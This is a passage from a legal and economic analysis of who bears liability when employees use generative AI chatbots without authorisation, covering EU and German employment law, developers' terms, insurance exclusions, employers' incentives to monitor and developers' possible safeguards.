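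French employers can recover damages from an employee only for *faute lourde*, which requires an intention to harm the employer, and neither the nurse nor the recruiter had that intention.

### Discipline and dismissal

Employers have dismissed people over AI use, but few published rulings so far address whether such dismissals were lawful. The known cases come mainly from law firms. In *Garner v. Kadince* (2025), a Utah appeal court dealt with a brief that cited a non-existent case. A law clerk had prepared the brief with ChatGPT, and the firm, which had no AI policy at the time, dismissed the clerk. The same year, the law firm Goldberg Segalla dismissed a partner who had used ChatGPT in a case for the Chicago Housing Authority despite the firm's ban. No court had to decide whether either dismissal was fair.

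The closest German decision is from July 2024, when a Munich appeal court upheld the immediate dismissal of a company board member who had repeatedly copied work emails with sensitive content to his private account. Pasting the same emails into a consumer chatbot also takes them out of the company's control. But board members have less protection than employees, and a German employer must usually warn an employee before dismissing them for misconduct. A recruiter who let a chatbot polish a rejection letter could expect a warning at most, but uploading 200 applications might justify dismissal.

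Discipline is harder to justify where the employer has made no rule. German employees must do their work themselves. Huber Araujo (2026), in *Arbeitsrechtliche Aspekte beim Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*, concludes that using a chatbot does not breach this duty if a human has enough influence on the result, which she thinks is true of most use of ChatGPT. On that view, the recruiter's near-automatic rejections are more likely to breach the duty than the nurse's calculation. In any case, employees may not enter business secrets into a chatbot.

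Australian commentary by the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer (2026) similarly distinguishes asking a tool a general question from uploading documents from a workplace dispute. The upload may disclose information about colleagues, witnesses and customers without their knowledge.

An English employer may discover an employee's unauthorised AI use only after dismissing them for another reason. According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal*, the discovery cannot justify the dismissal, but it may reduce the compensation. The tribunal can consider that the employer might soon have dismissed the employee fairly anyway.

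### What the developers' terms contain

If the recruiter used her own account, the company has no contract with the developer. Her contract is with the developer's Irish subsidiary, on terms the company has probably never read.

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* allow work use of a personal account but add special conditions for it. They also prohibit using output about people in ways that could affect them legally or significantly, for example in employment or medical decisions. The recruiter therefore broke her contract with the developer as well as her employer's rule. (The same prohibition can help OpenAI argue that recruitment is outside the system's intended purpose.)

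Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the European Economic Area go further and prohibit all commercial or business use. They apply only to consumers, defined as people acting wholly or mainly outside their trade or profession. Anthropic kept that definition when it revised the terms in October 2025. Someone who uses Claude mainly for private purposes and occasionally for work is still a consumer but breaks the ban on business use. Someone who opened the account mainly for work may not be covered by the terms at all, which leaves it unclear what the parties agreed.

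The table compares these terms with the two companies' business terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* name the contracting party, and ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, summarises the rule on training. The business liability caps and customer indemnities (promises to cover someone else's losses from a claim) come from OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), both of which have since been replaced.

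| | OpenAI, personal account | Anthropic, personal account | OpenAI, business terms | Anthropic, business terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's contracting party in the EU | Irish subsidiary | Irish subsidiary | Irish subsidiary, at least for data processing | Irish subsidiary |
| Work use | Allowed, except for important decisions about people | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| Training on the user's content | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out, with exceptions | Only if the customer agrees | No |
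| Cap on the developer's liability | For business use, 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is higher | Six months' payments or €100, whichever is higher | 12 months' payments (2025) | 12 months' payments (2024) |
| What the user may owe the developer | An indemnity, if the user is a business or organisation | Its losses after a serious breach | An indemnity for claims over content or prohibited use (2025) | An indemnity for claims over prompts or prohibited use (2024) |
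| Copyright indemnity from the developer | No | No | For API and Enterprise customers' output | For paid use that follows the terms |

On a €20-a-month subscription, the cap would be about €240 at OpenAI and €120 at Anthropic. A company that pays €30 a month for each of 500 employees would have a cap of €180,000 under either of the older business agreements. But those agreements generally excluded lost profits and other indirect losses, so the company could not count on recovering that much.

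Even if a user opts out of training, Anthropic still trains on conversations that it flags for safety review and on those that the user rates. If the recruiter clicked the thumbs-up button under her ranking, Anthropic would store the related conversation, including the applications, and could use it for training.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what its personal agents, called Dots, do on their behalf, and require users to supervise them in a way that suits the task. An office manager whose agent orders 100 boxes of paper by mistake could not rely on these terms to hold OpenAI responsible.

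Other developers have similar terms. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) analysed the consumer terms of six services in November 2025, including Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Mistral's Le Chat. All six disclaimed any assurance about quality, even to paying users. They also made users responsible for the output, although users have no control over how the model works and little information about it.

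### What the employer loses on a personal account

An employer that buys an enterprise account gets a data processing agreement, a promise that the developer will not train on its data by default, and some control over its employees' accounts. Under its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI also had to delete a customer's content within 30 days of the contract ending, with some exceptions. If the recruiter resigns, she keeps her personal account and the 200 applications in it.

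If she registered with her work email address, either developer may link her account to her employer's business account, and an administrator may be able to read her conversations. That could give the company the evidence it needs to answer the rejected applicant, but only if it has a business account with the same developer.

The employer also loses the copyright indemnity. Suppose a marketing assistant uses a chatbot to make an image for an advertisement, and a photographer sues because the image copies her work. OpenAI promises to cover such claims for customers of ChatGPT Enterprise and of its API, which companies use to build its models into their own software. The promise does not mention customers of ChatGPT Business, a separate plan, and does not cover people with personal accounts either. ConductAtlas quotes a similar promise by Anthropic, which covers only a customer's paid use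 that complies with the terms.

Even with an enterprise account, a company can lose this protection when staff use the tool for an unapproved purpose. OpenAI's promise does not apply if the customer's staff had no right to use the material they entered, ignored the safety features or should have known that the output was likely to infringe copyright. The company may lose its cover because one employee uploaded the photographer's picture and asked for something similar.

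Some employers have nevertheless chosen personal accounts. In a case that Huber Araujo describes, a company encouraged its staff to use ChatGPT and published guidelines, but left them to open private accounts and pay any charges themselves. The works council demanded a say. The Hamburg labour court rejected its claim in January 2024, partly because the company could not monitor staff without seeing who used ChatGPT or for what. The ruling makes it easier to introduce AI through personal accounts, but employers who do this give up the contractual protection described above. The ruling may also be unsafe to rely on, because the Federal Labour Court held in 2004 that it does not matter whether the employer itself has access to the data.

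### Which exclusions EU law overrides

The terms bind only the people who agreed to them. The patient and the applicant did not agree, so no cap or disclaimer limits the developer's liability to them. Even if they had, a developer cannot exclude product liability towards a victim by contract.

A private user also has strong protection. Under the EU's directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The directive on digital content requires the service to match the contract and what consumers can reasonably expect. It generally applies even if the consumer provides only personal data and no money. Pandit and colleagues argue that the terms they studied are potentially unfair. Both developers' terms preserve consumers' statutory rights, and Anthropic's liability cap expressly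 does not apply to death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

The recruiter probably cannot rely on consumer protection for her ranking, because she was acting in her profession. An account used for both work and private purposes is harder to classify. In *Schrems v Facebook* (2018), a case about jurisdiction, the Court of Justice held that someone who uses an online service over a long period stops being a consumer if the use becomes predominantly professional. If courts apply the same test here, an employee who asks a chatbot for recipes every evening keeps her protection if she also uses it at work once a month, but loses it if she comes to rely on it all day at the office.

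For business use, OpenAI's terms also replace the law of the user's home country with California law and send disputes to courts in San Francisco. Few employees would sue there over €240. An employer that is not a party to the terms is not bound by them, but it also has no contract to sue on. Most of its losses would be purely financial, which German tort law, for example, seldom compensates.

### Insurance that excludes generative AI

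US businesses usually insure against claims by outsiders through a commercial general liability policy. Many insurers use model wording from the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the analytics company Verisk. Until recently these policies did not mention AI, and neither did most cyber and professional liability policies, so it was unclear what AI-related claims they covered. The law firm Fenwick says insurers now tend to resolve this uncertainty by adding exclusions.

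In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big I, a trade association of insurance agents, describes the broadest, CG 40 47. That exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and some copyright claims. The second, CG 40 48 (Insurance Services Office, *Exclusion*, 2025), removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third, CG 35 08, is for policies that cover a company's products and completed work.

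The exclusions in CG 40 48 and CG 35 08 apply to injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. They do not require the insured company to have chosen, approved or known about the tool. Suppose a building company bans a chatbot, but a site supervisor asks it how much weight a scaffold can carry, and the scaffold collapses onto a passer-by. If CG 40 47 works the same way, the insurer can refuse to pay despite the ban. The company could argue that the supervisor's carelessness caused the accident, but American courts tend to read "arising out of" broadly.

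It is hard to tell how many policies contain these exclusions. *What construction companies should know*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, reports that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear. According to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, an Australian trade news article, commercial insurers have moved from discussing AI exclusions to implementing them, and insurers in many countries borrow the American wording.

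The exclusions would matter less in the two invented cases, even in the United States. Hospitals insure treatment errors through medical liability policies, and employers insure discrimination claims through employment practices policies. The three forms do not amend either type of policy, although insurers can write similar exclusions for both.

### Who bears a loss of €100,000

Suppose that the recruiter's breach costs her company €100,000 in Germany, on these assumptions:

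- The company pays €12,000 to the rejected applicant, €20,000 in data protection damages to all 200 applicants, €38,000 for lawyers and an investigation, and €30,000 to inform the applicants and repeat the recruitment. There is no fine.
- Its insurance covers the claims and the legal and investigation costs, €70,000 in total, apart from the first €10,000. The policy has no AI exclusion, and the insurer does not pursue the recruiter.
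- The recruiter earns €4,500 a month. The company had explained its ban to her but had not blocked any websites. A court finds ordinary negligence and makes her pay a fifth of the uninsured loss.
- She used a personal account that cost €20 a month.

The company first pays the full €100,000. The insurer reimburses €60,000, and the recruiter pays €8,000, a little less than two months' salary. The company bears the remaining €32,000.

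The developer pays nothing. Product liability covers neither discrimination nor purely financial loss, and the company has no contract with the developer. The recruiter could try to recover her €8,000, but she used the chatbot for a purpose that the terms prohibit. Even if she won, the cap would probably limit her to €120 or €240.

The table shows how the result changes if one assumption is different.

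| Change | Company | Recruiter | Developer | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €32,000 | €8,000 | €0 | €60,000 |
| Her managers tolerated the use, so the court finds only slight negligence | €40,000 | €0 | €0 | €60,000 |
| The policy excludes generative AI, and the court keeps her share at €8,000 because of her pay | €92,000 | €8,000 | €0 | €0 |
| The company is English, suffers the same loss and decides not to sue her | €40,000 | €0 | €0 | €60,000 |

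An enterprise account would probably not make the developer pay either. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised only that its services would match their documentation, and left customers to judge whether the output was accurate and suitable. If the applicant sued the developer over the ranking, the recruiter's employer might even have to cover that claim, because it would have promised to indemnify the developer. It owes no such indemnity when the recruiter uses her own account.

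## How the rules affect employers' human oversight

An employer usually pays more than anyone else when unauthorised AI use goes wrong, so it has a good reason to check how its staff use AI. But it may also have a reason not to check, because it would then have to answer for any breaches it found.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act divides the oversight of high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 is the provider's part, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives its current text. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse. It can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

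- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

Under Article 26(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but decides how to organise it. From December 2027, a company that buys a system for ranking applicants might choose a senior recruiter who knows the system's weaknesses, can overrule a ranking and has time to read the applications.

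In the AI Act, only Article 14 mentions automation bias, and it focuses on providers. The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this focus because it does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many applications a recruiter has to get through in a day.

### Why unauthorised use defeats both duties

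If the developer has effectively excluded recruitment, the recruiter's chatbot never had to meet Article 14, and nobody has designed it so that a person can check a ranking. Her company has assigned nobody to oversee it because it does not know she uses it.

The recruiter is therefore the only overseer. She is competent to judge applicants and free to ignore the ranking. But she used the chatbot to avoid reading 200 applications, and she cannot check its ranking without reading them. She also has a reason not to ask a colleague for a second opinion, since that would reveal that she broke the ban.

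An employer can make up for some of this by checking the work instead of the tool. If the hospital requires a second nurse to calculate risky doses independently, she will probably catch the tenfold error, whether or not anyone knows about the chatbot. A recruitment manager could read a random sample of the rejected applications. These checks work only if the second person redoes the work. In the Victorian child protection case, the worker's manager signed off the report with the error about the doll still in it.

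### Why liability can discourage monitoring

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives these reasons for making firms pay for their employees' wrongs: employees often cannot pay for the harm they cause, and an employer can often identify and discipline them more cheaply than the state can. Under strict liability, the employer pays however careful it was, so it should take every precaution that costs less than the liability it would prevent. The employer usually knows better than a court which precautions those are.

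This reasoning works less well for precautions that also reveal breaches. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, first described the problem in her 1994 article *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. Monitoring deters some employees, which lowers the employer's expected liability. But it also produces evidence about those it does not deter, which an authority may obtain. If this evidence raises expected liability by more than deterrence lowers it, an employer under strict liability is better off not monitoring.

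For example, suppose a biased recruitment round would cause €1 million of harm (an invented figure), and the employer must pay a penalty of the same amount if the authority finds out.

| | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the harm occurs | 2% | 1.2% |
| Chance that the authority finds out | 30% | 90% |
| Expected harm | €20,000 | €12,000 |
| Expected penalty | €6,000 | €10,800 |

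If monitoring costs €3,000, it is worthwhile for society because it prevents €8,000 of expected harm. But monitoring raises the employer's expected costs from €6,000 to €13,800, so the employer will not do it.

A higher penalty makes this worse. If the penalty doubles, the employer expects to pay €12,000 without monitoring and €21,600 with it, plus the €3,000 cost of monitoring. Monitoring triples the chance of discovery, so even if it were free, the employer would gain only if it cut the chance of harm by more than two thirds. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, an economic modelling paper, similarly finds that more severe punishment can reduce deterrence because it narrows the range of feasible monitoring.

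The problem affects only some precautions. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish policing measures, which make discovery more likely, from preventive measures, which do not. Reading chatbot logs is a policing measure. Supplying an approved tool or blocking a website is mainly preventive, so strict liability encourages it. An employer that thinks only of its liability has a further reason to block a website if the block drives staff to their own phones, because using those phones leaves fewer traces on the company's network.

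The effect is also much weaker when the harm is obvious without monitoring. A tenfold overdose will usually be discovered whether or not the hospital monitors chatbots. If the chance of discovery is 95% either way and the other figures stay the same, monitoring reduces the hospital's expected penalty from €19,000 to €11,400, and monitoring is worth €3,000. The rejected applicant, by contrast, sees only a rejection, so monitoring can greatly affect what he and the authority learn.

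The example leaves out employers' own losses. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 IBM study in which data breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations with high levels of unauthorised AI use. IBM sells security services, and the figure does not show that the AI use caused the difference. Still, an employer that worries about leaks of its own confidential information has a reason to monitor staff's AI use regardless of the law.

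### How large a reduction has to be

Lawmakers can solve the problem by reducing the penalty for employers that monitor their staff and report what they find, but in the example a small reduction is not enough.

| Penalty for an employer that monitors and reports | Expected penalty | Expected cost including monitoring | Cheaper than not monitoring (€6,000)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 million (no reduction) | €10,800 | €13,800 | No |
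| €500,000 | €5,400 | €8,400 | No |
| €250,000 | €2,700 | €5,700 | Yes |

Monitoring saves the employer money only if the reduction exceeds about 72%. But an employer that qualifies for the €250,000 penalty expects to pay only €2,700 for €12,000 of expected harm, so it has little reason to avoid risky uses of AI.

Arlen and Kraakman therefore recommend a high basic penalty with a large reduction for employers that do everything required. Those employers would still pay the harm divided by the probability of discovery. In the example, that is about €1.1 million, so the expected penalty is €12,000, the same as the expected harm. If the penalty for other employers is €3.3 million, not monitoring costs €20,000 and monitoring costs €15,000 in total. The employer will monitor, and it also bears the full cost of the risk it creates.

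The calculation requires information that authorities rarely have, such as how often breaches go undetected. Courts must also be able to tell good monitoring from bad. Arlen and Kraakman accept this difficulty, but argue that even a poorly specified duty to monitor will lead to some monitoring, whereas strict liability may lead to none.

American experience suggests that lawmakers tend to offer companies too little incentive to prevent and report wrongdoing. Since 1991, federal sentencing guidelines have reduced fines for companies that have compliance programmes, report crimes or cooperate. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, calculates that the reductions are too small to outweigh the greater risk of discovery, especially for large firms whose managers are involved. Crimes at listed companies lasted as long after the guidelines as before, which fits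 her argument but does not prove it. She thinks prosecutors created a stronger incentive when they began to let cooperative companies avoid conviction. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, she nevertheless opposes a complete defence for companies with compliance programmes. The Alabama judge came close to allowing such a defence by releasing Butler Snow.

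EU law gives employers much less certainty than they have in the example. Article 99 of the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, does not specify how much an employer's precautions, cooperation or self-reporting will reduce a fine, so the recruiter's company could not be sure of a 72% reduction. A lower fine also would not reduce the compensation the company owes the applicants.

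### Which reading of "deployer" rewards not knowing

An employer's incentive to monitor also depends on which of the three readings of "deployer" a court adopts. The table covers cases where the employer has forbidden the tool and the system is high-risk.

| Reading | The employer never looks | It looks and stops the use | It looks and lets the use continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every use for work is the employer's | Deployer, but seldom caught | Deployer for past use, caught more often, perhaps with a lower fine | Deployer, probably with a higher fine |
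| Only accepted use is the employer's | Probably not the deployer | Probably not the deployer | Deployer |
| Disobedient use is the employee's | Not the deployer, unless the ban is a sham | Not the deployer | Deployer if the manager's consent counts as the organisation's |

Under the reading based on acceptance, employers have the most direct incentive to stay ignorant of unauthorised use. An employer that never looks has no deployer's duties for the tool, and so no expected penalty under Article 26, while its staff still work faster. Looking has no legal disadvantage if the employer then stops the use, so employers that want the use to continue gain most from ignorance. This is awkward because the same reading best fits the Act's wording. Treating deliberate ignorance as acceptance would remove most of the advantage of not looking.

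Under the widest reading, an employer keeps its duties even if it does not know about the unauthorised use. Its ignorance only makes a breach less likely to be discovered. This is the problem Arlen describes, and a large enough reduction in fines would solve it. Under the reading that makes a disobedient employee the deployer, an employer benefits from publishing a ban and then not asking whether its team leaders ignore it.

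An employer can be liable under data protection law or through vicarious liability for AI use it knew nothing about, which limits the benefit of not knowing. But even data protection law slightly favours employers that don't know, because the 72-hour period for reporting a breach starts only when the employer becomes aware of the breach.

### Bans, approved tools and concealment

The best recent experiment on bans took place in academic peer review rather than a workplace. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied the International Conference on Machine Learning, where nearly 18,000 researchers reviewed papers. The conference had two policies on language models. One banned them, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge papers or draft reviews. The organisers randomly assigned some of the reviewers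 and papers to a policy.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted breaking it by using a language model, while 91.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using one. The ban therefore seems to have prevented a great deal of use. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one use that it did not allow. Many put their breaches down to workload or uncertainty about the limits. The two breach rates are not directly comparable, because using a chatbot to correct grammar broke the ban but not the permissive policy.

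These figures have other weaknesses. The survey's 1,486 respondents included the reviewers' supervisors and some reviewers who were not assigned at random. Some reviewers under the ban had asked for it, so staff who have a ban imposed on them may be less likely to obey it. Detection software classified only 52% of the reviews under the ban as written by humans, which suggests that some respondents hid their use, although such software makes mistakes. Reviewers also risked more than most employees, since the conference rejected the papers of those it caught. Five of the eleven researchers work at Microsoft and one works at Google, and both companies sell language models.

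Studies of employers are smaller and rely on interviews. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, the Australian research agency, studied 27 infrastructure operators. Only one reported no unauthorised use, and it had blocked unapproved tools soon after ChatGPT appeared. Early blocking may have worked, or the operator may have been unable to see what staff did on their own phones. Several interviewees expected bans to lead staff to use AI on personal devices instead, and one pointed out that staff can photograph their screens.

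Many of these operators supplied an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot. Interviewees thought this reduced unauthorised use but did not end it, because some staff were already used to ChatGPT or found the approved tool less capable. Some operators blocked public chatbots only once they had an alternative to offer. Most preferred to monitor staff and talk to them, though one interviewee's monitoring software had raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month, far too many to follow up with conversations.

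German companies report similar experiences. Högemann, Hauff and Thomas (2026) interviewed eight experts in IT management, security and data protection for *Von Schatten-IT zu Schatten-KI durch ChatGPT*. They conclude that a ban can be useful for a limited time, but only with a clear alternative and open communication. Where companies had not at first said whether chatbots were allowed, staff used them unofficially until the company blocked them.

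None of these studies measures whether an approved tool leads to fewer harmful mistakes. An approved tool gives the employer better contractual protection, but the recruiter could get the same biased ranking from it.

Employers also find it hard to learn about unauthorised use by asking staff. Canale and Soulis cite a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn study in which 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. When the Victorian department asked nearly 900 staff how they used such tools, ten replied. Employees who expect punishment have little reason to answer, so employers that want honest answers may have to promise leniency, for much the same reason that an authority has to promise it to employers.

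### How far an employer may watch

An employer that cannot rely on its staff's answers may want to read their conversations with chatbots. Privacy law limits this even if the employer has forbidden the tool. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), a company that had banned private use of its computers dismissed an engineer for sending private messages from an account he had opened for customer enquiries. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had not properly protected his privacy. Among other things, they should have examined whether the company had told him in advance that it might read his messages, and whether a less intrusive method would have been enough.

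In the same year, Germany's Federal Labour Court considered an employer that had secretly installed a keylogger, a program that records everything a person types. The court ruled that the employer could not use the recordings to justify a dismissal, because it had no concrete suspicion against the employee when it installed the program. The ruling matters for chatbots because employers most need to see the prompts staff type, and ordinary network logs do not show them.

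German employers also need the works council's agreement before they introduce technology that can monitor the behaviour or performance of staff. The AI Act does not override such rules, because Article 2(11) lets member states keep laws, and encourage collective agreements, that protect workers better, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows. If the monitoring software uses AI to evaluate how employees behave, it may be a high-risk system, and the employer would then have to tell staff and their representatives before using it.

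Employers can often learn enough through less intrusive methods, such as counting each department's visits to chatbot websites. Canale and Soulis built a program that looks for AI agents on Windows computers without reading any content. It shows the user a notice instead of blocking the agent. In tests on one computer, it found all 12 simulated agents in most runs, but when an agent ran only occasionally, it detected that agent in about one scan in three.

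### Whether a reviewer would notice the error

Even an employer that knows about the tool and assigns someone to check its output may not be well protected. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two effects of automation bias, following wrong advice and missing problems that the machine did not point out. The recruiter does both if she invites a weak applicant whom the chatbot ranked highly and overlooks a strong one near the bottom of the list.

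A 2025 experiment on hiring closely resembles her case. As *BiasLab* (2026) summarises it, people working without AI chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When they received recommendations from a racially biased AI system, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. This maximum shows that a person who makes the final choice can pass on almost all of a system's bias. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites the same experiment and earlier research that found human involvement to be an uneven safeguard.

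The evidence from medicine is less direct. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomised trials in which doctors worked on cases with or without AI. In the first, published in 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In the third, from 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion before or after the doctor. In none of the three did doctors with AI clearly outperform the AI alone. This comparison does not measure how often doctors catch the AI's mistakes, but if they were good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, they should have done better with it than it did alone.

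Explanations are not a reliable solution. *AI Consilium* also reports research in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even when the explanations contained errors. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. The nurse could have checked her answer in seconds, because 5 millilitres at 10 milligrams per millilitre contains 50 milligrams, not 5. An explanation that showed this step might well have prevented the overdose. A paragraph on why one applicant ranks above another doesn't give the recruiter a similarly easy way to check the ranking.

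People also rely less on AI if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. An employer could require recruiters to assess each applicant before consulting the AI system, but this would lose most of the time saved. An employee who secretly uses a chatbot to save time will not work this way voluntarily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. Employers control at least their employees' accountability, and can influence the task and interface by choosing the workload and the tool.

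### Blame for the nearest person

If review often fails, the person who was supposed to do it may still get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system may absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, after which much of the criticism fell on the operators and pilots.

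The recruiter and the nurse only partly fit this description. Nobody made them use a chatbot, and each could have done the work without one. But their employers may have contributed, for example by giving one recruiter 200 applications or leaving a ward short of nurses. It is convenient for a manager who set those conditions to blame the employee for breaking the rules.

Elish's argument applies better to a colleague who has to approve work without knowing that AI produced it. William Cranford did not know that ChatGPT had been used, but the judge still reprimanded him for Butler Snow's false citations. Cranford could at least have looked up the cases, whereas a manager who approves a shortlist of five applicants usually does not see the 195 rejected applications and cannot detect the bias from the shortlist alone.

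The argument also applies to the people employers will assign to oversight under Article 26(2). A company could appoint a recruiter to oversee an approved ranking system, give her a short course and expect her to confirm hundreds of rankings a day. If the system discriminates, the company will point out that a trained person approved every decision. An authority would have grounds to reject that excuse, because the article also requires "necessary support", and a reviewer without time to read the applications lacks that support.

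## How the rules affect developers' design choices

A chatbot's developer can see the prompt, which an employer usually cannot. When a recruiter asks a chatbot to rank 200 job applications, the developer's servers receive the applications and the request, while the recruiter's company sees at most that someone visited a website. But the developer does not know what the company allows or what the recruiter will do with the ranking. It also needs a reason to act on what it sees.

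### What a developer can detect

The table lists what a developer could do about unauthorised use at work, and where each measure fails.

| Measure | What the developer has to recognise | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Warning at the moment of a high-risk request | That the text contains job applications and the user wants a ranking | Whether the employer allows this, and whether the user reads the warning |
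| Refusal | The same, but more reliably, because a mistake blocks a legitimate user | Reworded requests, and where the user goes next |
| Showing sources and uncertainty | Nothing about the user | Errors the model is confident about, and bias, which has no source to show |
| Confirmation before an agent acts | Which actions are hard to undo | Whether the employee read the message or had authority to agree |
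| Separating work from personal accounts | Which accounts belong to an organisation, for example from the email address | Work done on an account with a private address |
| Logs | Nothing in advance | Conversations that the developer has deleted, and anything done outside the chatbot |
| Controls for employers | Which accounts the employer manages | Personal accounts and other developers' tools |

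Some of these already exist, such as administrative controls on enterprise accounts and the option to link accounts opened with a work email address to the employer's account. The developers' terms also restrict uses like the recruiter's, but a ban in the terms prevents little unless the chatbot responds when someone breaks it.

None of the measures detects whether the employer has authorised the use. The nurse's question could also be a nursing student's homework, and a lecturer might paste in invented CVs to show a class how biased rankings arise. Schnurr gives the example of university teachers who use a general assistant to draft exam exercises and sample solutions but grade the answers by hand. He finds it hard to say whether this is close enough to a high-risk use to count as one, yet a filter would have to classify it in a second.

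A developer can avoid the problem with safeguards that work for everyone. If the chatbot sends every division to a calculator program, the nurse gets the right answer whether or not her hospital has banned the tool. The developer can also submit the same CVs under different names and correct the model if the ranking changes. This would not remove every bias, because a CV can reveal ethnic origin in other ways, but the developer would not have to guess who is asking.

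### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Steven Shavell's 1987 analysis of accident law for the economic argument that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. If several parties can each reduce the harm, any party that isn't liable will tend to invest too little in doing so.

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer €2 million a year and cuts the expected harm from €10 million to €6 million (these figures are invented). It is worth building because it prevents €4 million of harm. But if the developer bears only a quarter of the harm, the safeguard saves it only €1 million, by cutting its expected payments from €2.5 million to €1.5 million. The developer therefore has no financial reason to build the safeguard, and would have one only if it bore more than half the harm.

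A quarter may be too high for the cases considered here. The developer pays nothing for the biased ranking, and the injured patient will probably claim against the hospital. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice, especially since full information about developers' risk management is not public.

Employers and victims bear the other three quarters in the example, so the safeguard would save them €3 million. They could in theory pay the developer the €1 million it is short, but they are thousands of organisations and individuals, and many of the organisations do not know that their staff use the tool.

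The usual objection is that developers are the wrong people to hold responsible. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that the developer of a single-task system knows its final use and often works with the customer, whereas many uses of a general-purpose model are hard or impossible to foresee. The paper links this to a general reluctance to hold developers of general-purpose systems liable for downstream harm. An employer, by contrast, knows its own staff, workload and applicants.

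A developer can argue convincingly that it did not foresee an unusual use. This argument is weak for the recruiter's and the nurse's uses, because OpenAI's terms expressly list employment and medical decisions about people among prohibited uses.

Employers' knowledge also doesn't justify leaving out the developer's safeguard. Suppose employers can spend €1 million on checks, such as having a second nurse verify risky doses, that prevent a further €2 million of harm whatever the developer does. Both the checks and the safeguard are then worth their cost. The table assumes that the law divides the whole loss between the developer and employers in fixed shares.

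| Developer's share of the loss | Developer saves by spending €2 million | Employers save by spending €1 million | Who has a reason to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €0 | €2 million | Employers |
| 25% | €1 million | €1.5 million | Employers |
| 50% | €2 million | €1 million | Neither gains or loses |
| 75% | €3 million | €0.5 million | Developer |
| 100% | €4 million | €0 | Developer |

No fixed split of the loss gives both the developer and employers a clear reason to act, because raising one's share lowers the other's. A rule based on what each did can work better. Suppose whoever skips a worthwhile precaution pays the entire loss. If employers do their checks, the developer pays €8 million without the safeguard and at most €6 million with it, including its cost. If the developer builds the safeguard, employers pay €6 million without checks and at most €5 million with them.

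The tests for a defective product and for an employer's negligence both come close to such a rule, since each compares what a party did with what others could expect of it. But to apply them, courts must know which precautions were worthwhile, and that is hard to know for a chatbot that changes every few months.

### Safety that customers pay for

A developer that faces no liability may still invest in safety if its customers will pay more for a safer model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The firms bear the cost of accidents, for instance when the chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice. A safer model is therefore worth more to them, and the provider can charge more for it.

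The provider captures only part of the gain, however, so it may invest too little. If the firms pay by subscription and also do some safety training of their own, the provider invests φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the level that would be best for the industry, where φ is the provider's bargaining power and ρ measures how well its safety training carries over to the firms' own tasks. Both lie between 0 and 1. If both are 0.5, the provider invests a quarter of the best level. Making the provider liable for accidents has a limited effect, because it can recover the cost through its fees.

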